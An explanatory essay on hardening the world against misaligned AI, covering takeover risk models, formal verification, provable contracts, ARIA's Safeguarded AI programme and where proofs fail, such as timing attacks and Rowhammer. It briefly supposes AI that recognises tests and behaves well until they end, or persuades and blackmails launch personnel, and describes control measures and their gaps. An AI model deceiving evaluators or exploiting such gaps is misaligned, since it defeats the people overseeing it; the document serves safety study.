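# Hardening the World Against Misaligned AI, Instead of or Alongside Alignment

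## What hardening means and how it differs from alignment

In AI safety, hardening means changing the world outside an AI system so that hostile action by the system fails or does limited damage. A software company hardens its product by removing the flaws an intruder could use, and a hospital hardens its records by keeping backups that nobody can erase over the network. Alignment, the better-known approach to the same danger, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend.

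Researchers use "alignment" for several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one of them as takeover avoidance, under which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines a misaligned system as one whose goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In the sense that matters for hardening, a misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject.

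An AI can learn the wrong goal without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training had exposed the difference. The larger worry is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, might have a wrong goal and be able to pursue it despite human resistance. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others dismiss the whole scenario.

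A bank checks references to try to hire clerks who won't steal, and it also keeps its money in a vault that takes two people to open. Careful hiring corresponds to alignment and the vault to hardening. The vault has the advantage of protecting against burglars and honest clerks who have been fooled, as well as dishonest clerks. But clerks have to handle money for the bank to do any business, and a clerk with authority to move money can misuse it without opening the vault.

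### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

The bank's two precautions work on different parts of one calculation. For AI it looks like this:

*risk = P(a powerful AI attempts a catastrophe) × P(the attempt succeeds)*

Alignment lowers the chance that AI systems try to defeat humanity, and hardening lowers the chance that they succeed if they try. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes the risk in the same two parts: that AI systems aim to defeat all of humanity combined, and that they succeed.

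Suppose the chance of an attempt is 20% and the chance that it succeeds is 50%. The risk is then 10%, and halving either number lowers it to 5%. In the extreme case where success is impossible, the risk is zero whatever the AI's goals are, which explains much of hardening's appeal to people who doubt that anyone can check the goals of a very capable AI.

The product doesn't show that the chance of success depends on the attacker as well as the defences. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity, for instance through access to critical systems or permission to make payments. Propensity affects the chance of an attempt, while capabilities and environment affect the chance of success. Hardening changes only the environment.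 A firewall that holds against this year's model may do little against next year's, so an estimate of the chance of success should specify which AI it is for.

The number of attempts also matters. If defences hold the chance of success to 1% per attempt, and a hundred AI systems each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, because defenders learn from each failure and attackers might too. Lowering the chance of success also makes attempts less likely, because an AI that expects to fail has less reason to try.

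Some bad outcomes involve no attack at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) divides the probability differently:

*P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without the catastrophe)*

E is an existential outcome, meaning extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, or the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. p_cat is the chance that AI brings about a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q_cat is the chance that humanity comes through that catastrophe with its future intact or recoverable. Offline backups and spare infrastructure raise Q_cat, so they count as hardening even when they don't prevent the catastrophe. The two-factor product models attacks, which are mostly what hardening addresses. The formula's last term can include gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Defences against intrusion do not help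 there, because no one is breaking in.

### Carlsmith's safety range

In his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the task as keeping each AI developer's capability frontier within its safety range over time. The capability frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely.

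In Carlsmith's account, safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range lie, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when it comes too close to that edge. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime with a heat lamp, look for it with a weak flashlight, or stand still. Extending the range all the way to superintelligence would achieve what Carlsmith calls victory, which means avoiding loss of control and gaining the main benefits of the technology. Stopping short for good would be "costly non-failure", which is safe but gives up some of those benefits.

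Carlsmith treats hardening the wider world as a form of safety progress, alongside work on an AI's motivations. Both hardening and local restrictions on a system's own operating environment limit a rogue AI's options, but Carlsmith separates them. The difference matters when there are many developers, because a local restriction only protects people from the AI of the developer who applies it. Carlsmith counts the hardness of the wider world among the collective factors, which shape every developer's safety range at once. Published alignment research is also a collective factor, but a careless developer can ignore it, whereas a power grid without exploitable flaws gives some protection even against that developer's AI.

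Carlsmith also argues against demanding too much of such defences. He imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, which could then easily take over the world in many different ways. Somebody who insists on safety even in that world may end up arguing for a highly coercive, centralised global government, with all its other dangers. Carlsmith would rather improve the odds across the range of plausible worlds, including quite hard ones.

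### Replacing alignment, backing it up, or buying time

People who recommend hardening can mean three quite different things by it. A useful concept for this discussion is a theory of victory, an account of how a set of actions would lead to a world where AI catastrophe is no longer likely. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (Katzke and Bullock, Convergence Analysis, 2024) borrows the term from warfare and requires a plausible path to an end state with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years.

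The boldest claim about hardening is that it can replace alignment, because a sufficiently hardened world would stay safe even with a misaligned superintelligence in it. This requires every route of attack to have a near-zero chance of success for as long as such systems exist. Testing the claim requires evidence on whether any protection stays equally strong as the attacker becomes more intelligent, and whether such protection covers every route, including persuasion of the people who control access. A single open route would refute the claim. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, expects that safety with superintelligent agents will eventually require at least some control over their motivations, though he does not find this totally obvious. A Convergence Analysis post treats defensive acceleration, which is closely related to hardening, as one of three candidate theories of victory,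 alongside a moratorium on advanced AI and a single AI-backed enforcer. It concludes that defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to another theory than alone.

A more modest claim is that hardening adds a second layer, which limits the harm when alignment partly fails. Evidence for this would show that a defence stops or contains attacks in practice, and that it fails for different reasons than alignment does. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the other, both fail together one time in ten. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety and that it will take defence in depth, the "Swiss cheese" approach of stacking slices whose holes lie in different places. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*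 (2026) similarly argues from the weaknesses of alignment that technical alignment should complement political, institutional and societal measures, not substitute for them.

This is probably the easiest of the three claims to accept. Bengio and colleagues describe a layer of "societal resilience", made up of measures that resist a shock, absorb it, speed recovery or help society adapt afterwards. Against cyberattacks, these include multi-factor login, segmented networks and offline backups. But they find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. The support comes largely from other fields, such as disaster planning and public health.

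The remaining claim is that hardening gives researchers more time to work on alignment. Defences that would not stop a superintelligence might still hold for some years against weaker systems. Testing this claim means comparing how fast defenders close holes with how fast AI capabilities grow, and estimating how much alignment research gets done in the meantime. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Hardening raises the upper end of that zone. Carlsmith also lists ways the hope could fail. The zone may not exist, because the first systems that are useful enough are already too dangerous. Development may pass through it too quickly for it to matter. Or people may fail to get the useful work out of the systems.

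People often use evidence for one of these claims to argue for another. A proof that important software has no memory errors supports using hardening as a second layer, and perhaps to buy time, but it does very little to show that hardening can replace alignment. A convincing demonstration that a superintelligence could talk its way past any human guard would refute the replacement claim, but there would still be plenty of reason to fix the software.

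### From nanotechnology to defensive acceleration

The replacement claim predates the recent debate. In 1986 Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, proposed an "active shield", a network of systems that would detect and stop attacks with molecular machines. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI beyond the human level. They reasoned that even if the first AGI is perfectly contained, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release one. After that, only rules enforced by other systems can limit it, and that enforcement is no more reliable than the computers it runs on. They concluded that the world must be safe against cyberattack before it can be safe against AGI.

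Peterson and colleagues were sceptical of making safety depend on giving a superintelligence the right goal, because they thought this would require humanity to first resolve philosophical questions that people have disputed for thousands of years. They preferred many AIs that check one another, as the branches of a government do. They also listed ways to get good behaviour from an agent: selecting it carefully, inspecting its internals, limiting what it may do, explaining the request clearly, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. Selection and inspection are close to alignment, while limits on action are closer to hardening.

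Peterson and colleagues' strongest claim is that formal security is independent of the attacker's intelligence. It rests on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine-checked proof, that a system meets a precise specification. Consider an electronic lock with one secret key, a string of 128 ones and zeros. The specification is that, for every possible input, the lock opens if the input equals the key and stays shut otherwise. Testing cannot establish this because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs to try, but a proof can, by showing that the only instruction that opens the bolt runs after a comparison with the key, and only if every digit matches. A proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, then confirms the reasoning. Since no wrong input opens the lock, even a more intelligent burglar can't find one. The proof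 covers only the lock's program, so a burglar could still get in by breaking the hinges or obtaining the key.

They saw adoption as the obstacle. By their account, most of the techniques for building largely secure computers dated from the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar software industry had grown up without them. A security mechanism that cost even 3% more was very unlikely to spread. They hoped secure systems could grow inside the old ones and slowly replace them, much as building codes strengthen a city against earthquakes one renovation at a time.

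Several related proposals appeared in 2023. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommended "hardening" society, though against human misuse of AI rather than misaligned AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed mathematical proof as the way to control AI more intelligent than its makers. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Convergence Analysis traces Buterin's idea back to Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

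By 2025 Carlsmith was writing about hardening the world specifically against rogue AI, with AI doing much of the work. AI systems could verify code, watch for rogue activity, detect manipulation and help develop medical countermeasures. They could also compete in the ordinary economy, which would leave a rogue system fewer easy ways to gain money and influence. This answers the 2017 worry about cost, at least in principle, since enough cheap AI labour could change how secure the world's software is, but it requires trusting the AI that does the work.

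### The offence-defence balance

All three claims require defenders to have enough resources to prevent attacks. The offence-defence balance is the usual term for how many resources a successful attack takes compared with preventing it. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* treats this balance as a crux in the dispute over whether humanity could defend itself against a misaligned AGI, and therefore over how likely extinction is.

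The blog The Course Correct explains the offence-defence balance with two imaginary countries. One wants to seize half of its mountainous neighbour's territory, and attacking would cost three times as much as defending, so the ratio is 3:1 and favours defence. If the invader wants the whole territory, the defenders must spread their forces more thinly, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. An attack in the other direction has its own ratio. If that ratio is 1:6, multiplying it by the original 3:1 gives 1:2, and both countries have some reason to strike first, even though the mountainous one costs less to defend than to attack.

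The blog concludes that there is no single offence-defence balance. Each ratio applies to one attacker, one defender and one objective, and an improvement in one place can do damage elsewhere. In the blog's example, a country has a neighbour with contagious biological weapons, which the neighbour has never dared to use for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. When the country walls itself off from its neighbours, it removes that fear.

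The objection limits what we can infer from defensive successes, but it does not refute hardening, and The Course Correct itself recommends "careful defensive steering" as part of a broader package. Success in cybersecurity is little evidence about biology, because a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day at almost no cost per copy, whereas a vaccine has to be given to one person at a time. A good average across domains isn't much reassurance either, since a capable attacker would look for the domain where the ratio is worst.

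## How a mathematical proof is meant to stop a more intelligent attacker

Peterson and colleagues wanted formal proofs to protect computers against attackers of any intelligence. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proofs about AI systems themselves as well as the computers, machines and institutions those systems could attack. They call this the only path that guarantees control.

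### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

The argument rests on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what a true theorem rules out. It also relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, so that humans can check proofs that only an AI could find.

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings doubles with every extra binary digit, so a proof 100 binary digits long is one of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. Searching them all is hopeless, but checking one only requires reading it through. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal proofs whose checker is 300 lines of code and can handle nearly all of mainstream mathematics.

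They expected AI to speed up the search by splitting proofs into parts. Searching separately for the two halves of a proof 100 binary digits long, for example, leaves about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ candidates in total, over 500 trillion times fewer than searching for the whole proof at once. AI has since become good at finding such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

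This suggests a division of labour in which an AI may write a program and its proof, but humans control the specification and the proof checker. If a misaligned AI writes a harmful program that violates the specification, no valid proof exists, so the checker rejects whatever the AI submits and the program never runs. People have to understand the specification and the few hundred lines of code in the checker, but they don't have to follow the proof or find out what the AI wants. Anything harmful that the specification fails to forbid will still get through.

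Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything short of proof is unsafe. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way and, if malicious, will use it.

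But defenders usually know only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists, and such a system may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without an explicit proof. They reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This seems to be the better argument for proofs, since it concerns what defenders can know and does not assume that every unproven system will be compromised.

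### From proof-carrying code to meta-contracts

The first of the proposal's four main parts is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. George Necula introduced the idea in a 1998 thesis, and early applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain basic programming errors.

Suppose a program copies an incoming message into a space 64 bytes long. If a sender can supply 80 bytes, the last 16 overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and intruders have long used flaws like this to take over computers. The specification is that the program never writes outside the 64 bytes. The code compares the message's length with 64 and stops if the message is longer. The proof shows that the copying instruction runs only after that comparison, so it never goes past byte 64. The receiving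 computer checks the proof before it runs the program. If somebody removes the comparison, the old proof no longer fits the code, and nobody can write a new one because the program no longer meets the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect powerful proof-carrying systems to be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary code. A language model might write the code directly, or a second AI might extract it from the first one's network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute. Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason for the code to perform worse, because they think the great advantage of neural networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned. But they worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code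 might already have to be an AGI, so the method could come too late. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so a rule that only verified ordinary code may run would shut them down.

A proof offers no protection if the attacker can use a computer that doesn't check it. The proposal therefore includes provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that trains and runs most AI) that won't run code without a proof. They compare such a restriction to a law of physics that software on the chip could not break.

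Provable contracts extend this to actions in the world. They are secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal rule before allowing it. The idea generalises blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a transaction automatically when certain conditions hold. Tegmark and Omohundro apply it to nuclear weapons. Military personnel now follow launch rules in classified manuals, and an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. A provable contract would set exact conditions for a launch and leave less to the discretion of a few people. As evidence that humans manage such things badly, Tegmark and Omohundro mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. The example also shows a limit of their proposal, because a provable contract that required the right code would have accepted eight zeros too.

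Rules also need to change, but anyone who can change a rule can get around it. Provable meta-contracts therefore govern how people create and modify other contracts. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine refuses to make any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. A meta-contract could require signatures from five out of seven national health agencies before anyone shortens the list, so an attacker would need to steal or extort five keys. Meta-contracts could also require contracts to obey local laws. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a top-level meta-contract that requires every other contract to satisfy basic human values, though those would be far harder to specify than a number of signatures.

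All of this depends on hardware that an attacker may be able to access physically. Manufacturers already sell chips with protected areas for secret keys, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, and some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro also want a proof that a device with sensors for things like temperature, radiation and movement will detect every physically possible attack, and they list this as a research challenge. They note that an attacker who can't take over a device may still be able to disable it by making it erase its keys.

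### The bioterrorism example

Tegmark and Omohundro use a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, to illustrate how the parts would work together. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture. The group hires a laboratory to make the DNA and assemble the virus, disperses the virus over a populated area with AI-controlled drones, and afterwards spreads its message through AI accounts on social media. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a check at every stage. The table lists their rules and what someone would have to build and install to enforce them.

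| Stage | Rule | What enforcement would take |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | Design software produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | A formal definition of "safe for humans", a biological model good enough to prove it, and control over other design software |
| Running the AI | Data-centre GPUs run only certified programs | A proof checker in every powerful chip, a standard for certification, and a plan for chips already in use |
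| Getting the chips | Factories sell only GPUs with the safety checks built in | Verified chip designs, protected production lines, and inspections that can find a hidden back door |
| Making the DNA | Synthesis machines start only with a proof of safety | Secure controllers and tamper detection in every machine, including old ones |
| Dispersing the virus | Drones fly only with a proof of safety | Tamper-resistant flight controllers and reliable sensors for location and cargo |
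| Spreading the message | Accounts need proof that a human is behind them | Credentials for real people, and platforms that demand them |

The terrorists need to get through every stage up to dispersal, so a single check that always works would prevent the attack. But each check has to cover every device of its kind. If there are 10,000 synthesis machines in the world and 99% of them have the secure controller, the terrorists still have 100 machines to choose from. Old GPUs in a warehouse or a home-built drone could also lack the necessary checks.

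The checks also vary widely in difficulty. A rule that a drone controller must refuse flights over a stadium is fairly clear. Proving that a new molecule is safe for humans would require a mathematical model of what it does in the body, which biologists usually have to learn by experiment. A more realistic synthesis machine might check for a valid signature from a screening authority. It would then provably enforce the authority's decision, but no proof would show that the decision was right.

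Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Control over chips would also allow other restrictions, such as GPUs that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the arrangement to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically. Governments would have to make the checks mandatory worldwide, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

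### The guarantee in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought this proposal and several related ones into a common framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system, using three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of the environment, including how the AI's actions affect it.
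- A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do.
- A verifier supplies a proof or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For a guarantee in the form of a probability, we can write:

*P(specification violated, given the world model) ≤ ε*

Here ε is the highest acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set it by collective deliberation. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system obeys the specification for every input, which makes the risk zero within the model. Where that isn't possible, the verifier might prove an upper limit on the risk, or at least estimate one with a method that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

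Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and can ask to open a valve that is dangerous to open when the pressure is above a certain limit. The specification is that the valve never opens while the pressure is above that limit, and the owners accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day, so ε = 0.0001.

The world model describes two pressure sensors that fail independently and that the AI cannot influence. Each wrongly shows a safe pressure at most once in 1,000 readings. A small controller between the AI and the valve checks one request every half hour, or 48 a day.

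The verifier first proves that the controller's code opens the valve only when both sensors show a safe pressure. A dangerous opening therefore requires both sensors to be wrong at once, which has a probability of at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With 48 opportunities a day, the daily risk is at most 0.000048, which is below ε, so the system passes. The calculation does not depend on the AI's goals, so the limit would hold even if the AI were trying to blow up the plant.

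The world model only has to give a maximum failure rate for the sensors, and the verifier assumes the worst case within it. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability, as well as ordinary probabilistic uncertainty. But the model's other assumptions still have to be right. If both sensors sit on a pipe that freezes and makes them fail together once in 10,000 readings, the daily risk could be almost 0.5%, nearly 50 times the limit, even if the proof contains no errors.

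Getting the same assurance from testing would be very hard. To be 95% confident that the daily risk is below 1 in 10,000, the owners would need about 30,000 days (more than 80 years) without a dangerous opening. Even then, the result would apply only if the AI and its surroundings kept behaving as they had during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A deceptive AI could also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

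Dalrymple and colleagues use civil engineering as their model for the future. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging about what theory can do for safety, but it involves natural forces such as rivers, not an intelligent attacker looking for a bridge's weakest point.

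### Proofs about an AI and proofs about its targets

In the valve example, the verifier proved something about the controller that blocked the AI, not about the AI itself. Writers on provable safety often discuss both kinds of proof together, but the distinction matters for hardening.

A proof about an AI or its outputs might show that a neural network running an electricity grid never sends a command that overloads a line. A proof about infrastructure might show that the grid's firewall lets through only permitted messages, whoever sends them. Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU needs both a proof that the chip always enforces its rule and a proof for each AI program that runs on it.

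A proof about one AI does not protect against another. A careful company could verify its own system, but a criminal group or a careless competitor would skip verification unless all the world's powerful chips blocked unverified programs. A verified firewall works against anybody's AI, and its owner can install it without any AI developer's permission. Carlsmith distinguishes local restrictions on one system from the hardness of the wider world, and by that distinction only the firewall is hardening in the full sense.

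Proofs about infrastructure are also easier to state. "Never write outside these 64 bytes" describes a program, whereas "never harm anyone" describes the world. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of what the second sort of specification might look like:

*P(someone is harmed when the AI acts, but not when it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴*

The comparison with doing nothing avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway. But to calculate the probability, the verifier needs a formal definition of harm and a world model that predicts what would have happened without the AI.

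Still, proofs about infrastructure only offer safety from other people's AI. A firewall may keep hostile systems out of the grid, but it gives the operators no reason to let a powerful AI run the grid. People who want to use such an AI for important work need some assurance about its commands, and proofs about the AI itself would make it safer to use.

### How ARIA's programme changed direction

The research programme Safeguarded AI has moved from the first use of proof towards the second. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has put £59m into it. The programme's original director was David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework.

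The programme began with the idea of a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes this as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. In Dalrymple's account of how to build one, AI systems of roughly human ability would help experts write a world model and a specification, with humans reviewing every change. Other AI systems would then train a controller for the job and search for a proof that it meets the specification under all the starting conditions in the model. Once a verified checker accepts the proof, the controller can be deployed. The controller could be far more capable than any human, because its intelligence does not affect whether the checker accepts the proof.

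Sometimes nobody can prove in advance that a controller will always act safely. One alternative in Dalrymple's thesis, which works even if the controller is a complete black box, is to check each action just before it happens. A verifier determines whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety after the action. If it could not, or if the check takes too long, the backup takes over. This is safe because the previous check established that the backup could recover from the current state.

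Dalrymple's larger hope was for a global scientific consensus that people should use frontier AI, the most capable systems available, only inside arrangements with quantitative guarantees. Such systems would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AIs, after which it would be safe to release the full potential of superhuman agents. Dalrymple used game theory to argue that companies and states could each find it worthwhile to stick to this plan as long as the others did, assuming it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

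The first big change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18m competition shortly before full proposals were due. The money was for a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Specialised training to write proofs and world models therefore looked much less valuable, since ordinary models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have succeeded. The programme would instead concentrate on tools that any capable AI could use, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

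Nora Ammann later took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change of direction. First, AI had progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18m to tooling. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on societal resilience instead, starting with cybersecurity.

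According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses would not become openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now regards as false. This connects the two reasons, because once anyone can obtain a dangerous AI and run it without a gatekeeper, the gatekeepers at responsible companies don't protect everyone else. Neither reason is a technical objection to gatekeepers, and the new thesis still includes work on verified AI controllers, but ARIA no longer relies on the world agreeing to use them.

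The new focus has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that produced formally verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), expert attackers could not break it, even on a manned helicopter. The method did not spread because it took too much labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. Ammann hopes that AI can now do this work fast enough to protect software that whole societies depend on.

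ARIA invited proposals on 20 May 2026, with £20m initially available. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, so secrecy does not protect the component. ARIA reports that it has since committed £22m to eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices.

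The call rests on the ambitious claim that proofs can give defenders the fundamental advantage in "pure cyber", where an attacker can only send data to a machine. ARIA excludes from this category tricking employees, exploiting misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers and using physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

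## Where the protection of a proof ends

An attacker can get around a proof by tricking an employee, but an attack can also succeed where the proof applies. Even if the proof's reasoning is sound, the attacker can do harm that the specification permits or make one of the model's assumptions false.

### Harm that the specification permits

In 2005, researchers proved that the procedure by which a phone and a wifi router agree on an encryption key keeps the key secret and stops outsiders from forging its messages. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven broke the encryption. An attacker could replay one of the procedure's messages to make the phone install the same key again. This reset a counter meant to make each packet's encryption different, and the repeated counter values let the attacker decrypt traffic. Both proven properties still held, but the proof did not cover whether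 a device installs each key only once.

Manufacturers could repair that omission once they knew about it, but others are much harder to fix. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) imagines a program that sends an ordinary series of requests to someone else's database server and happens to trigger a bug nobody knows about. To forbid this, the program's specification would have to describe every way any other system on the internet might break. The commenter thinks proving the database server secure against attack would be far more manageable, because that proof has to describe only the server.

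### Machines that do not match the model

Suppose the proven program in the electronic lock compares a guess with the 128-digit key from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. The more correct digits a guess starts with, the longer the lock takes to reject it. A burglar with a precise clock can work out where the first wrong digit is, change it and try again. Each failure reveals at least one more digit of the key, so the burglar needs at most 129 attempts, compared with up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ without the clock.

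The proof is still correct, because only the right key opens the lock, but its model doesn't include timing. Cryptographers have known about timing attacks since the 1990s, and their usual remedy is to compare every digit, even after finding a wrong one. Power consumption and radio emissions can also reveal secrets, and a proof can rule out only the leaks that its model includes.

Hardware can also behave in ways the model rules out. Proofs about software normally assume that a bit in memory changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014, researchers showed that reading the same rows of a memory chip many thousands of times in quick succession could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. A year later, security researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program full control of the computer. A proof that programs can't write to each other's memory would not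 have helped, since the attacking program never wrote to the memory it changed. Chip makers have since added protections, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

### A false proof that the checker accepts

The proof checker is a program and may have bugs. For years, a component of Coq, a widely used system for formal proofs, confused different cases of a data type that had more than about 256 of them. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found that this made it possible to prove a contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an attacker who exploited such a bug could certify that any program meets any specification.

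This is probably the easiest gap to narrow. The faulty component existed to speed up calculations, and a smaller checker can do without it. Defenders can also run each proof through several checkers, written by different people in different ways, so that a false proof would have to exploit a mistake in every one. This helps little if all the checkers run on the same compromised computer.

### Cryptography rests on unproved assumptions

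Proofs about encryption and digital signatures usually depend on a mathematical conjecture. In RSA, one of the most common signature systems, each public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can sign documents as the key's owner. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, but cryptographers rely on its difficulty because people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed.

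In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind made attacks on an old form of RSA cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two results, one on forging signatures and one on factoring. Another group had already carried out the forgery method in September. The title of TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) indicates that this method does not involve factoring. The attacker needs a device that will sign data the attacker chooses. After about four billion signing requests and a lot of computation, the attacker can produce a signature that the device never made.

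The September group used 1,380 core-years of computation over five months (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two DeepMind agents repeated the attack in under four days with 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and no human debugged their work. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years, so forgery takes less than a thousandth of the computation. A defender who tracked only progress in factoring would have missed this attack.

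The agents gained most of their speed from better code and organisation. They attacked a simulated device, using a test problem whose answer was known. The attack also fails if the device itself computes the short digital fingerprint it signs, as many do.

The factoring result, which nobody has yet implemented, concerns attacks on many keys at once. After preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key would take about one-thirtieth as much. Breaking 100 keys would then take roughly as much computation as breaking four or five does now. Antipov reports no practical break of RSA with keys of 2,048 bits or more, and US standards have long ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit keys.

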